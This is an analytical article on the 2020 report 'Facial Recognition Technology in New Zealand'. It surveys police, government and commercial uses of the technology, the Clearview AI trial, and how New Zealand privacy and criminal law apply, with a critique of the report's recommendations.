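# "Facial Recognition Technology in New Zealand: Towards a Legal and Ethical Framework" (Lynch, Campbell, Purshouse and Betkier, 2020)

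## The report and the uses of facial recognition it found

*Facial Recognition Technology in New Zealand* (2020) examines how public agencies and businesses in New Zealand use facial recognition technology (FRT) and how the law should control it. FRT is software that measures a face in an image and compares the result with stored faces. Four legal academics wrote the report: Nessa Lynch and Marcin Betkier of Victoria University of Wellington, Liz Campbell of Monash University in Australia, and Joe Purshouse of the University of East Anglia in England. The New Zealand Law Foundation, a nonprofit, funded the work. The authors found that FRT was already in wide use and concluded that New Zealand law hardly restrained it. They made 15 recommendations, including a moratorium on live use by police.

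The team's expertise was mostly in criminal justice. Lynch had led an earlier Law Foundation project on how police collect and keep suspects' DNA, and Purshouse had written a doctorate on police surveillance and privacy in English law. Campbell sat on the ethics group that advises British ministers on biometrics and forensics. Betkier was the exception, a data privacy lawyer with a computer science degree and 15 years in the IT industry. The team's background probably explains the report's emphasis. The report covers banks and airports, but the authors say that their main interest is use by the state, and they call policing probably the most controversial use.

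According to Victoria University of Wellington's *Facing up to the challenges of technology*, the grant was more than $50,000, Lynch was principal investigator, and work began in June 2019. The project consisted of desk research and consultation, and did not test any systems. The authors reviewed the literature, wrote an issues paper, and held a workshop in Wellington in October 2019. Police, the Department of Internal Affairs and the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) sent representatives, so the workshop included several of the agencies whose systems the report describes. The Privacy Commissioner also attended. Much of the specific detail came from requests under the Official Information Act, New Zealand's freedom of information law. Journalists at the broadcaster RNZ and the news site Stuff had made many of those requests and shared what they received. Covid-19 delayed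 the writing, and the text was mostly final in October 2020, with some additions up to late November.

The report came out on 4 December 2020, three days after a new Privacy Act took effect. RNZ's *'Regulation gap' for facial recognition technology, law expert says* (2020) was the main press account. Lynch told RNZ that the infrastructure for mass surveillance existed and that police seemed to be using it in a "relatively restrained manner", but that outsiders had no way of knowing. Purshouse thought New Zealand's protections were structurally weaker than Britain's, but better on who may go on a police watchlist. Mark Evans, speaking for the police, welcomed a public debate, said that police did not run facial recognition on live cameras, and promised quarterly reports on new technology. Louise Taylor of the AI Forum, an industry body, warned against over-regulating but agreed that the law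 had gaps, and named policing as a place to start. In the trade press, Biometric Update's *New Zealanders have a big plan for public facial recognition* called the report possibly the most detailed case yet for regulating governments' use of the technology, but wrongly credited it to the Law Foundation, which had only funded it.

### How the software works

Facial recognition starts with an image from a camera or an existing file. The software looks for faces in the image, then scales, rotates and aligns each one so that pictures taken at different angles can be compared. An algorithm extracts the features that distinguish one person from another and stores them as a set of measurements called a face template. It then compares that template with one or more already on file. If it finds a match, it alerts a human operator or triggers an automatic action.

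Lynch and colleagues list reuse, disclosure and deletion as steps after the comparison because they expect many of the legal problems to arise outside the matching itself. For example, an accurate match can still rely on a photo that someone provided years earlier for a different purpose.

"Facial Recognition Technology in New Zealand" follows the European Union's rights agency in dividing uses into verification, identification and categorisation. Verification is a one-to-one comparison that checks that a person is who they say they are, as when an airport gate compares a traveller with a passport photo. Identification is a one-to-many comparison, in which the software searches a database, or a watchlist of wanted faces, for somebody whose name the operator may not know. Categorisation estimates a person's sex, age or ethnicity from the face without naming them, although the report notes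 that such estimates, combined with location data, could still end up identifying someone. Its survey includes advertising screens at an Italian railway station that detected the faces of people walking past and estimated their age, gender and mood, without recognising anybody.

At the same error rate per comparison, identification is more likely than verification to produce a false match because it compares a face with many others instead of one. Suppose, for illustration, that a program wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. A border gate makes one comparison per traveller, so an impostor with a stranger's passport has a one-in-a-million chance of getting through. Searching a database of 800,000 people for somebody who is not in it takes 800,000 comparisons. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^800,000, or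 about 55%.

Facial images are also easier to collect than fingerprints or DNA. A camera can capture someone's face from across a street without their knowledge, and most people cannot go about their lives with their faces covered.

### Government systems

The survey covers a wide range of uses, including the recognition of sheep, lost pets and red-bellied lemurs. *Facial Recognition Technology in New Zealand* describes it as a high-level summary from public sources and consultations, "not exhaustive, nor particularly detailed". That description is fair, because many entries rest on a single news story or on marketing by suppliers, who can exaggerate. Daon, an Irish company that provided face checks for Internal Affairs, advertised pioneering work on "facial black lists" in a case study about the department. In *Government facial recognition tech deal offers wide access* (RNZ, 2020), Internal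 Affairs said Daon had overstated what it was doing. The findings are best read as a partial picture of late 2020.

The government uses are the best documented. Internal Affairs had used FRT in producing passports since 2012 and put a replacement system into service in September 2020. It also ran RealMe, an online identity service with almost 800,000 verified users, which people use to renew a passport, file a tax return or apply for a student loan. Applicants must supply a photo to get a verified identity. The RealMe privacy statement, which Lynch and colleagues quote, says that the department will keep this photo for future one-to-many matching to detect fraud, so it will be among the photos the department searches when looking for fraud by other people. The department may also reuse the photo, and the video that proves the applicant is a live person, to retune the software.

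At the border, 1.15 million passengers went through the automated SmartGates in the summer of 2015–16. Immigration New Zealand, a part of MBIE, collected photos from visa applicants and used FRT mainly to catch people with more than one identity. The report records cases of people being wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected. A person of interest left the country on somebody else's passport. Customs then reviewed its gates and announced in 2019 that an officer would check in person any passenger a gate rejected. In 2016, the automatic passport renewal system rejected a photo of a New Zealand man of Asian ethnicity because it registered his eyes as closed.

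The largest item is a contract that Internal Affairs signed in December 2018 with Enterprise Services New Zealand, the local subsidiary of the American company DXC Technology. The subsidiary would run the facial recognition used for passports for ten years and manage the photos and data of 4.5 million people, work the department had previously done itself. The software, NeoFace, came from the Japanese company NEC. Biometric Update's *New Zealand renews airport facial biometrics contract with NEC and partner* put the price at NZ$20 million. The deal drew attention because other public agencies could join it, and private organisations could ask to, without the expense or publicity of their own tender.

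Internal Affairs assessed the privacy risks in January 2020, more than a year after signing. RNZ reported from the released documents that the department rated two of the five risk categories high (the scale of the data and its sensitivity) and one medium. Under the department's own criteria, those ratings called for a full privacy impact assessment, a study of a project's privacy risks and ways to reduce them. The department discussed the matter with the Privacy Commissioner and did not do one. It argued that the new system performed the same functions as the old one and involved no new sharing between organisations. That is a reasonable point about purpose, but it does less to address the concern about scale, since the department had itself noted that nobody can repair a biometric identity once it is compromised, and a private company would now be managing all of them.

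Lynch and colleagues report NEC's statement that police were not using its facial recognition. Two months before the report came out, RNZ wrote that the police's new system ran on NEC's NeoFace software, the same software as the passport system. Both statements could be true if NEC meant the period before the new system went live, but the report does not mention the conflict.

The expansion that critics feared from the DXC contract has not happened. By July 2024 no other agency had joined, and Internal Affairs was keeping the contract going only for continuity, according to RNZ's *Govt agencies slow to take up facial recognition contract* (2024). Internal Affairs has added a separate face-matching service, Identity Check, which more than 75,000 people had used by September 2024, according to the department's *Identity Check Bias Evaluation*. At Immigration New Zealand, a biometric upgrade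 begun in November 2018 had delivered nothing by the time MBIE stopped it in November 2025, as the ministry acknowledged (MBIE, 2026). The upgrade and a linked project cost $50.7 million, according to Sugue's *MBIE confirms botched biometric projects costs blown out to $50.7 million* (2026). The old system is still running. By November 2026 the ministry was approaching suppliers about a narrower replacement, according to News Wire's *Immigration New Zealand starts hunt for a new biometrics system* (2026), an AI-written summary of RNZ's reporting.

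### Police

New Zealand Police kept their photographs in a database called Photo Manager, which already had some facial recognition. In 2018 they asked suppliers for a more powerful system. They wanted to compare stills from security cameras with the stored faces, and the stored faces with each other. They also wanted to search for scars, tattoos and clothing. The database would have separate sections for prisoners, suspects, firearms licence holders, missing persons and people on the child sex offender register.

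Police chose an American company, DataWorks Plus. One of its executives told Stuff that the algorithm would cut hundreds of thousands of images down to a top 100, from which an investigator would pick the best match. Nearly everyone on such a list is the wrong person, by design, so much depends on the investigator. Victoria University of Wellington reported that Rachel Dixon, a deputy privacy commissioner from the Australian state of Victoria, had told the project's 2019 panel that people find it very hard to believe a machine's match is wrong. The authors could not establish whether police had switched the upgrade on in September 2020 as planned. Biometric Update's *Controversy trails facial recognition projects for New Zealand* put the upgrade's cost at about $9 million and reported the Police Minister's remark that police had not sought his consent.

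The report gives two figures for the number of prisoner images police held. Drawing on the police's privacy assessment for the upgrade, it lists "1.85 from 800,000 individuals", where the missing word is presumably "million". Elsewhere it gives 1.5 million images of the same 800,000 people. Either total is plausible, at about 2.3 or 1.9 photos per person, because police have arrested some people more than once. The 800,000 figure matters more, because it is the number of people a search could turn up. Police expected to add about 50,000 prisoner records a year. They also held photos of 245,000 firearms licence holders, who need not be suspected of any crime.

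A review that Police Commissioner Andrew Coster ordered in May 2020 revealed other tools. The police's own Assurance Group carried it out, and police published it that November. It listed BriefCam, which searches security footage for a known face or a particular car, and NewX, which searches seized or collected data for faces, guns and tattoos. Cellebrite, which extracts data from lawfully seized phones, had a facial recognition feature that police said they had not used. The reviewers judged the police's use of new technology "reasonably conservative and carefully thought-through", though they found that police had missed chances to consult outsiders before some trials. Police were assessing their own work, but the review made public a list that nobody outside the organisation had previously had.

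Police said they did not use live FRT, which identifies people on a camera feed as they pass. Lynch and colleagues accepted this but noted, in a passage RNZ quoted, that police had just agreed to buy a system capable of it and that no law prevented them from using it. They were also not persuaded by the distinction police drew between live and stored footage, because they thought the effect on people's rights was much the same.

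Coster ordered the review because of Clearview AI, an American company that had gathered about 3 billion images from social media and other websites in a searchable database. Members of a police high-tech crime unit approached the company in January 2020. According to RNZ (2020), a police briefing showed that they became interested only after seeing press coverage of Clearview and receiving an official information request asking whether they were using it. During a free trial from February to March, they uploaded photos of police staff and suspects. The wanted people included "Irish roof contractors" and people whom police described as apparently "of Māori or Polynesian ethnicity".

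The software produced only one successful match in the trial, and police stopped using the software. Andrew Chen, a facial recognition researcher at the University of Auckland, told RNZ (2020) that this was unsurprising because a database built largely from American sources would not contain many New Zealanders. Lynch and colleagues are less reassured by the failure, because if the data was at fault and the algorithm was sound, somebody could fix the problem by collecting more images of New Zealanders' faces.

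Accounts of the trial differ on several points, including the number of searches. RNZ's *Police 'stocktake' surveillance tech after Clearview AI facial recognition trial* (2020) reports that police ran "hundreds of searches". The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, summarised figures that a detective inspector gave Stuff: 150 searches of police volunteers and about 30 of people of interest, involving roughly five suspects. By these figures, police ran about 180 searches, mostly of volunteers, so "hundreds" is an exaggeration.

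The dispute that made headlines was over whether the trial had been authorised. RNZ's *Police trialled facial recognition tech without clearance* (2020) reported that the unit had consulted neither its own bosses nor the Privacy Commissioner, and the Justice Minister, Andrew Little, said that the senior police hierarchy clearly had not endorsed the trial. The police review found that an internal governance group had approved it, "albeit not at Executive level". The report gives both accounts without reconciling them, but they are broadly compatible, because the approval came from too far down the organisation. The Independent Police Conduct Authority (2020), the police watchdog, summarised the review as finding that the internal group had approved the trial and that nobody had consulted the Privacy Commissioner or the Government Chief Data Steward, the official responsible for data standards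 across government. These were the outsiders whose job was to raise objections. A briefing by New Zealand Police also mentions a meeting of legal, privacy and technical experts on 14 February, so the unit was not acting entirely alone.

A less noticed disagreement, over whether police used the system in real investigations, seems more serious. According to the report, the police review describes the trial as a "short, non-operational test", but RNZ reported that police had used the system on a live robbery investigation as well as on some test cases. The searches for real suspects fit RNZ's account much better. If RNZ's account is right, police put the faces of people under investigation into a foreign company's system before anyone had done the formal legal review and privacy impact assessment that police later said investigative use would have required.

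### Businesses

Lynch and colleagues cover private companies partly because the state buys from them and exchanges data with them. Most of the business uses they found were for verification. Most or all New Zealand banks said they used FRT to check customers' identities. Westpac matched images when people opened accounts, Heartland Bank used FRT to comply with anti-money-laundering rules, and BNZ let customers log in to its app with their faces. Customers in these cases know about the check and usually want it to succeed.

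Casinos adopted FRT earlier and used it more extensively. They used it to identify cheats at the door and gamblers who had asked to be kept out, a rare case in which people have a reason to want their own faces on a watchlist. During the pandemic SkyCity, which runs casinos in New Zealand, used FRT to record who had visited, in case health officials needed to trace contacts.

In May 2018, staff at a New World supermarket in Dunedin took a man aside after wrongly identifying him as a shoplifter. Foodstuffs, the parent company, admitted that some of its stores used FRT to look for people on existing lists of suspects. It would not say which stores, so shoppers who objected could not tell which ones to avoid. The Prime Minister and the Privacy Commissioner both voiced concern about accuracy. Two other large chains, The Warehouse and Mitre 10, were reportedly trying out the technology by January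 2020. That August, when Auckland was back under Covid restrictions, a New World there drew criticism for asking customers to lower their masks at the entrance so that the cameras could scan them.

Employers had also begun to use FRT to clock staff in and out. KME Services dismissed a worker who refused to use its face-scanning timecard system. In 2019 the Employment Relations Authority, which rules on workplace disputes, found the dismissal unjustified because the company had introduced the system without proper consultation or safeguards.

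## Why the authors found existing law too weak

In 2020 New Zealand had no statute written for FRT, so Lynch and colleagues examined how the general law would apply to it. They concluded that police could probably use live FRT in public without special permission, that a court might well admit the results as evidence, and that the Privacy Act would not seriously restrict anyone's use of it. Because no New Zealand court had ruled on FRT, much of their argument relies on analogies with cases about ordinary cameras, and some of these analogies are stronger than others.

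Suppose police point a live FRT camera at a street protest. The software matches a marcher with a photo on a watchlist and an officer confirms the match. Police then charge the marcher with an assault committed during the protest and want to use the match to prove identity.

### Whether police may use the camera

New Zealand courts have mostly held that police, like anyone else, may do whatever the law does not forbid. The Court of Appeal applied that rule to video surveillance in two 1997 cases, *Fraser* and *Gardiner*. In *Gardiner*, the camera filmed some activity through the window of a house with a telescopic lens, and the court still found nothing unlawful. The authors also read the Search and Surveillance Act 2012 as letting police carry out surveillance in a public place without a warrant if they do not trespass. No law forbids facial recognition technology, so police may probably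 use it at a protest.

The main challenge to that rule came in *Hamed v R* (2011), where New Zealand's Supreme Court considered hidden, motion-activated cameras that police had placed on Tūhoe land in the Urewera Ranges. Police suspected a group of holding military-style exercises there with firearms and Molotov cocktails. All five judges agreed that police had trespassed and had therefore obtained the footage improperly. A camera on a public street involves no trespass, so the marcher cannot rely on that finding.

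Chief Justice Sian Elias went further than her colleagues and considered the secret filming unlawful even without a trespass, because no statute authorised it. In her view, private citizens may do anything the law does not forbid, but officials need a law that permits what they do. She also thought Parliament better placed than judges to decide how much surveillance police need. Parliament can gather evidence about the effect on innocent people, whereas judges in these cases usually see people who have broken the law.

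Lynch and colleagues prefer the Chief Justice's view but accept that it was a minority one. They say that a majority in *Hamed* confirmed the ordinary rule. Justice Tipping did so explicitly, but Justice Blanchard's judgment rests mainly on trespass and defective warrants. The Chief Justice's view also seems to fit FRT better, because police using FRT are not comparable to a private citizen, who may film a march but cannot check the marchers' faces against the police photo database.

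One objection to her view is that she relied partly on the lack of legislation on covert filming, and Parliament has since legislated. It responded to *Hamed* with a temporary law that let police go on using covert cameras, and then passed the 2012 Act. But that Act deals with when police need a warrant and does not cover comparing faces with a database. The courts have also moved some way towards her view. In the case that led to the Supreme Court's decision in *Tamiefuna v R* (2025), the Court of Appeal found that police have no general power to photograph people in public and keep the images.

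### Whether the scan is an unreasonable search

Section 21 of the Bill of Rights Act protects everyone against "unreasonable search or seizure". A marcher whose face was scanned would have to show both that the scan was a search and that it was unreasonable.

The judges in *Hamed* disagreed about what a search is. Justice Blanchard thought that police conduct a search when they intrude on a reasonable expectation of privacy, and that people on a road or in a park cannot reasonably expect nobody to watch them. He said this might differ if a camera captured things invisible to the naked eye, for example by infra-red. Justice Tipping preferred a broad definition that included watching people through a device, and would have considered privacy when deciding whether the search was reasonable. The Chief Justice thought that people could reasonably expect the state to leave them alone even in public.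 She warned that modern technology would otherwise leave very little of the right against unreasonable search.

In *Lorigan v R* (2012), a drug case, the Court of Appeal considered whether police video surveillance was a search. Police had set up a video camera with a landowner's permission, and later a second one with night vision. Both filmed only areas visible from the street. The court held that filming with the ordinary camera was not a search, but filming with the night-vision camera was, because it captured images that the naked eye could not see. Lynch and colleagues reason that live facial recognition is probably a search too, since no human observer could do what it does.

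The night-vision analogy is the weakest in their argument. A night-vision camera reveals something hidden, but an FRT camera captures a face that everyone in the street can already see and adds a name to it. Justice Blanchard's exception was about the images a camera captures. In a footnote, he said that privacy legislation or the civil law could deal with how police later use images from a public place. On that approach, the matching might not count as a search. The marcher could argue more strongly from Justice Tipping's broader definition, or from the point that people in a crowd usually expect to be anonymous even though they know others can see them.

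Later rulings on number plates show how a court might reject both arguments. RNZ (2024) reported on District Court challenges to police use of Auror, a private platform that hosts images from cameras run by shops and others. Police searched it more than 600 times a day. In one ruling, the court found no invasion of privacy for vehicles and people in public spaces. That case concerned cars, and District Court rulings do not bind higher courts, but the same reasoning would easily apply to a camera at a protest.

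If the scan is a search, it is probably a reasonable one under *Lorigan*. The Court of Appeal accepted the night-vision filming in that case because no law prohibited it, a citizen could lawfully have done the same, and the camera pointed at a public road. The lack of any law therefore helps police show both that the filming was lawful and that it was reasonable. The marcher could cite Justice Blanchard in *Hamed*, who wrote that section 21 gives the state no power to search and that a search is lawful only with a warrant, a statute or a licence. That is hard to reconcile with *Lorigan*, but the Supreme Court of New Zealand refused leave to appeal from *Lorigan* in *L v R* (2012).

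The facts of *Lorigan* are also very different. Police were watching one property in a drug investigation. At the protest, they would be scanning everyone who walked past. Nearly all of these people would be suspected of nothing, and they would be exercising their rights to free expression and peaceful assembly. The authors decline to predict whether a court would find this reasonable, which seems right, as the answer would depend on the watchlist, the purpose and what police did with the data.

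### Whether a court would exclude the match

Even if a defendant won on section 21, the judge could still admit the match as evidence. Under section 30 of the Evidence Act 2006, a judge first decides whether police obtained the evidence improperly. If the camera was lawful and the search reasonable, the evidence is admitted. If not, the judge must decide whether excluding the evidence would be proportionate to the impropriety, taking account of "the need for an effective and credible system of justice". The judge may consider, among other things, how important the breached right was, whether police acted deliberately or recklessly, how good the evidence is and how serious the charge is.

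*Hamed* shows how much the charge can affect whether a court admits improperly obtained evidence. The court excluded most of the hidden-camera footage against seven defendants who faced only firearms charges, but admitted the same footage against four others whom prosecutors also accused of taking part in an organised criminal group. Justice Blanchard, whose approach matched the result, thought police had breached both groups' rights equally seriously. By the same logic, a court would be more likely to exclude an improper FRT match if the marcher were charged with minor disorder than with serious violence.

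A fair trial also depends on the defence knowing how police made the match. Lynch and colleagues cite a study of the New York police by Clare Garvie of Georgetown University. Garvie found that officers had searched with sketches, heavily edited photos and pictures of celebrities said to look like the suspect. The authors argue that police should at least disclose the original image, any edits, the matches they discarded and the system's error rates.

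They think FRT is most likely to reach a New Zealand court through a dispute over evidence. Police may have scanned thousands of faces, but only the person on trial can ask a judge to exclude evidence, so the dispute would do little to help the others who were scanned.

### What the Privacy Act adds

The Privacy Act covers everyone the camera scans, because a face that software can link to a person is personal information. It also binds companies, which the Bill of Rights Act mostly does not. But Lynch and colleagues describe the Privacy Act as a permissive law that allows almost any use of personal information within the limits of its information privacy principles. They found that none of the 2020 Act's 13 principles was critical to whether an organisation could introduce FRT.

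The principles do look weak when applied to the protest. Principle 1 requires a lawful purpose, and finding wanted people is one. Principle 2 requires an organisation to collect information from the person concerned, which a camera pointed at that person arguably does. Principle 3 requires it to tell people about the collection, but police need not do so if that would prejudice law enforcement, defeat the purpose of the collection or be impracticable. Principles 5 to 9, which cover security, access, correction, accuracy and deletion, affect how police run a system more than whether they may have one. Principles 10 and 11 limit the use and disclosure of information, with exceptions much like those to principle 3. Principle 12, which was new in 2020, covers sending information overseas.

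The authors think Principle 13 probably doesn't cover face templates. The principle stops one organisation from giving a person a unique identifier that another organisation has already assigned, such as a tax or passport number. A template is derived from the person's own face, and nobody assigns it. If templates did count as unique identifiers, organisations would struggle to use templates of the same person's face.

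The authors spend less time on principle 4, which forbids collecting personal information in ways that are unfair or unreasonably intrusive. It is the marcher's best argument because it has no exception for law enforcement. But the principle is vague, so police would decide for themselves whether scanning a crowd was fair, and their decision would be challenged only if someone complained.

Complaining is also slow. People cannot enforce the principles in an ordinary court, except for the right to see information that a public agency holds about them. They must complain to the organisation, then to the Privacy Commissioner, and then to the Human Rights Review Tribunal. In most cases they must also show that the breach harmed them. A marcher whom the software scanned but did not match would find that difficult, and might never learn of the scan. The authors write that the law addresses the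 risks only after they "have already eventuated".

The Act also gave all personal information the same level of protection, so a face template had no more than an email address. The authors think this is wrong because a person cannot change their face after a leak, and because FRT can link someone on the street to an existing online profile of them. They point out that New Zealand already had special rules for biometrics in immigration. The Immigration Act 2009 sets out when officials may collect biometric information, limits its use in automated decisions and requires a privacy impact assessment. The Privacy Commissioner could also have issued a code of practice for biometrics. The Law Commission, the government's law reform adviser, suggested in 2011 that the Commissioner consider one, but the Commissioner did not issue one until 2025.

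The Privacy Act also gives people no right to refuse or withdraw consent. Telling someone about a camera produces what the authors call "soft consent", which need not be explicit and cannot be revoked. They admit that real consent has problems too, since people rarely read privacy policies and often do not understand them. They also accept that consent is the wrong tool for public agencies, which need information to do their jobs. The lack of a consent right therefore matters mainly when private businesses, such as supermarkets, use the technology. For public agencies, the authors would rely on privacy impact assessments, which the Act did not require.

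The authors also raise concerns about a schedule to the Act that let police use passport photos from Internal Affairs and driver licence photos from the Transport Agency. They call this access very broad and say it fell outside the Privacy Commissioner's oversight. The access looks narrower from the purposes they list, which include confirming the identity of someone in custody or receiving a summons, and stopping an offender from leaving the country in breach of a sentence. None of these plainly covers identifying a stranger in a crowd, though police could check that person's passport photo after an arrest. The stronger objection is that only police could check whether a search had a permitted purpose. The authors asked for details of the technical arrangements but received no reply before publication.

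The Privacy Act might not have helped the marcher at trial either, because of *R v Alsford* (2017), a Supreme Court of New Zealand case about a suspected cannabis grower's electricity records. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, which took part in the case, police had asked three power companies for the records, and the court had to decide whether police should have obtained a production order, which compels a company to hand over information. Lynch and colleagues read the majority as holding that a breach of the privacy principles may be irrelevant to section 21, and that the test is whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information. If the person had no such expectation, police can ask for the information without a production order.

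At the protest, police could ask nearby shops for their footage and run FRT on it. Even if the shops breached principle 11 by handing it over, a judge might not count the breach when deciding whether the search was unreasonable. Chief Justice Elias provisionally disagreed with the majority on this point too. The authors' account was a fair reading in 2020, but *Alsford* no longer has the same force. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Court decision summary Tamiefuna v R*, the Supreme Court has since held that the privacy principles are relevant to section 21.

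### The European comparison

The authors use European Union law to show what stricter rules would look like. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the union's main privacy law, biometric data used to identify someone is a special category of data that organisations may not process unless an exception applies. For a business running live FRT, the exception is usually explicit consent, which the customer must give before the scan and can later withdraw. The business must also offer another way in at no extra cost. A shop could comply by scanning only people who press a button, but not by scanning everyone at the door. The Netherlands and Croatia have relaxed the rules for some security uses.

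The better comparison for the protest is the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, because the GDPR does not govern policing. The directive does not require consent either, but police may use biometric data to identify people only when "strictly necessary" and with safeguards, normally under a law that authorises it. Police must also assess the risks beforehand if they are likely to be high. Lynch and colleagues think this test would rule out scanning everyone on the streets of Wellington or Auckland for people on a police watchlist. It might allow police to search at one event for people they had arrested at the last one.

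The authors also see weaknesses in the European rules. Police must tell the public about the cameras, but this also warns the people police are looking for, so police have little reason to do it well. British regulators found that most vehicles police used for FRT had few or no markings, and that people might not see the signs before the cameras scanned them.

### *Bridges* and the route to court

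The main test of police FRT under European-style law was a Welsh case. South Wales Police began a trial of live FRT in 2017, using £2.6 million of government money. The cameras scanned Ed Bridges, a campaigner from Cardiff, on a city street and again at a protest outside a defence exhibition. Police had publicised the trial, and the system almost immediately deleted the data of people it did not match. Bridges sought judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body has acted lawfully.

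Bridges lost in September 2019. The High Court accepted that the scans affected the right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. But it held that the common law allowed police to carry them out, because FRT did not involve entering a home or touching anyone. It also held that data protection law, official codes and the force's own policies provided enough control. Lynch and colleagues call the distinction between physical and other intrusions "too blunt", since the secrecy of a face scan can make it more intrusive than taking a fingerprint.

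In August 2020 the Court of Appeal unanimously ruled for Bridges. It found that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the interference was not "in accordance with the law", as Article 8 requires. Police had also carried out an inadequate data protection assessment and had not properly checked whether the software was biased. But the victory was narrow, because the court thought the intrusion proportionate and did not require Parliament to pass a statute. Lynch (2020) explained in *Facial recognition technology is here. New Zealand's law is nowhere near ready* that British police responded by refining their policies and guidance.

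The authors claim that nobody could bring a similar judicial review in New Zealand "due to the constitutional structure of the jurisdiction". They connect this with declarations of inconsistency, in which a court formally states that a statute breaches the Bill of Rights Act but leaves the statute in force. They say that courts could make one only if a bill then before Parliament passed. This contradicts their own account of *Attorney-General v Taylor*, a case about a law that stopped all prisoners from voting. The Supreme Court held in that case in 2018 that courts already had the power. The 2020 bill added a duty on the government to respond. It became law in August 2022, and the Attorney-General must now report a declaration to Parliament, after which the responsible minister must present the government's response.

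Declarations are irrelevant in any case, because Bridges challenged what the police had done, not a statute. Section 3 of the Bill of Rights Act expressly applies that Act to the executive and to anyone performing a public function under the law, so a New Zealander can seek judicial review of a police decision to use FRT. The courts' inability to strike down statutes under the Act does not prevent such a challenge, since there is no statute at issue.

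The authors' own discussion of *Baigent's Case* (1994) also undercuts the claim. Police had allegedly carried out an unreasonable search of a house whose occupant had done nothing wrong. Excluding evidence would not have helped someone who was not on trial, so the Court of Appeal held that courts could award damages, even though the Bill of Rights Act mentions no remedies. An innocent person whom police scanned at a protest would be in much the same position.

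New Zealand law is weaker in the rights a claimant can rely on. The Bill of Rights Act contains no general right to privacy, so a claimant bringing a case like Bridges would have to persuade a court that the scan was a search, or that it limited some other right such as peaceful assembly. New Zealand also had no general duty to carry out a privacy assessment and no direct equivalent of the British equality duty, so two of the three arguments that succeeded in Bridges would probably fail there. Lynch had put it more accurately in August 2020, when she wrote that Bridges relied on statutes without "direct equivalence" in New Zealand.

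The argument about discretion is more likely to succeed. Section 5 of the Bill of Rights Act allows only limits on rights that are "prescribed by law", and Chief Justice Elias argued in *Hamed* that this means the same as the European requirement. If a court agreed, and accepted that the scan limited a protester's rights, police would have to show which law set limits on their watchlist and their choice of location, and they would have struggled to do so in 2020.

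## Is the Privacy Act enough? Recommendations 1 to 8 and the response

The Privacy Commissioner's office mostly enforces the Privacy Act after somebody complains. Lynch and colleagues wanted rules that organisations would have to meet before using an FRT system, and most of their first eight recommendations serve that aim. The Commissioner's office thought in 2021 that the existing law was adequate, but changed its mind in 2022. In 2025 the Commissioner issued a code of practice for biometrics.

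### What the authors recommended

"Facial Recognition Technology in New Zealand" treats some uses of FRT as more dangerous than others. A small voluntary service that compares one image with another is low risk if people can refuse and still get what they came for. The risk is higher when agencies share photos, or when people must submit to a scan to get a passport or driver licence. The high-risk list includes systems that scan crowds, recognise people from a distance, infer moods or are used in criminal cases. By these criteria, a supermarket camera that checks every customer against a watchlist is high risk, even though a private company runs it.

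Recommendation 1 would create a special legal category for biometric information, with stricter procedures and better security. The suggested definition is Scotland's, which covers any physical or behavioural characteristic that could identify someone, alone or together with other information. Recommendation 2 would let people object to the use of their information, have it erased and move it to another organisation. Parliament had left such rights out of the 2020 Act, although the Privacy Commissioner and campaign groups had asked for more individual control. These rights would help someone whose bank holds their face template, but they would be less useful to a shopper under live FRT, because the system has to scan a face before it can identify someone who has objected.

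Recommendation 3 was to consider creating a Biometrics Commissioner to oversee how state agencies collect, keep, use and destroy biometric information. Scotland had already created such an office for its police. "Facial Recognition Technology in New Zealand" suggested that the New Zealand commissioner could sit within the Privacy Commissioner's office and also look after Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori should control data about Māori.

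The authors gave most detail on recommendation 4, which would make privacy impact assessments compulsory for high-risk projects. The assessments they had read disappointed them. Some did not describe the system properly, and agencies tended to analyse the effects on themselves instead of on the public. Under the proposal, an agency would have to:

- describe the project and where the information goes
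- identify the effects on privacy and on society
- look for ways to reduce the harm
- show that the project is necessary and proportionate
- collect as little information as it can.

An agency would also have to consult the people affected, use independent assessors and publish at least a summary. Replacing an old system would no longer be an excuse for skipping the assessment, as it had been for Internal Affairs. "Facial Recognition Technology in New Zealand" cautions against involving the Privacy Commissioner too early, because the Commissioner also investigates complaints and might face a conflict of interest.

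Recommendation 5 concerned the Algorithm Charter, a voluntary set of principles for government algorithms that police, MBIE and other agencies had signed in 2020. The paper approved of its contents but pointed out that nobody could enforce it, and suggested annual reports from the agencies, supervision by the government's Data Ethics Advisory Group (of which Lynch was a member), or a way for individuals to complain. Recommendation 6 was that state agencies should be open about their use of FRT, including error rates, because most of what the public knew had come from journalists and researchers.

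Recommendation 7 is that the Privacy Commissioner issue a binding code of practice for biometric information, which could make privacy impact assessments compulsory. Australia had a voluntary code but revoked it in 2012 because too few organisations had signed up.

Recommendation 8 was to limit the sharing of facial images. Police should not be able to run general speculative searches of the passport or driver licence databases, and sharing agreements should be public and properly supervised. To illustrate the scale of sharing, the report cites more than 250,000 police queries to Immigration New Zealand in under a year, compared with 362 Customs queries of Corrections data. The comparison is weak because the police queries went to immigration records and, as the report acknowledges, many may not have involved a photo. The figures show that police routinely check people against other agencies'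 records, but not that they search faces speculatively.

### The case that the Act could cope

In October 2021 the Commissioner's office published a position paper on biometrics. Its announcement, *Taking the measure of biometrics* (2021), described the paper as partly a response to concerns about FRT and mentioned the 2020 report's call for more regulation. According to the IAPP's *NZ privacy commissioner outlines regulation of biometrics* (2021), the office considered the Act's principles and regulatory tools "currently sufficient" and did not agree that new rules were needed.

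The main argument for this view is that the Act regulates information rather than any particular technology. The law firm Simpson Grierson, in *The Privacy Commissioner consults on biometrics* (2022), explained the office's reasoning that general principles can adapt to new technologies and risks. A statute about faces might not cover software that recognises people by their walk. The Commissioner could also explain, without waiting for Parliament, what the Act's ban on unfair or unreasonably intrusive collection meant for FRT.

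The position paper did a good deal of this. According to *OPC releases position on biometrics regulation*, by the law firm Lane Neave, the office expected organisations to do a privacy impact assessment for every biometric project and to get independent checks of a supplier's accuracy claims. The assessment should include a strong business case, an analysis of whether the use was targeted and proportionate, and consideration of the Bill of Rights Act as well as the Privacy Act. Recommendation 4 also contains much of this. The two sides largely agreed on what a careful organisation should do, but disagreed about whether the law should require it.

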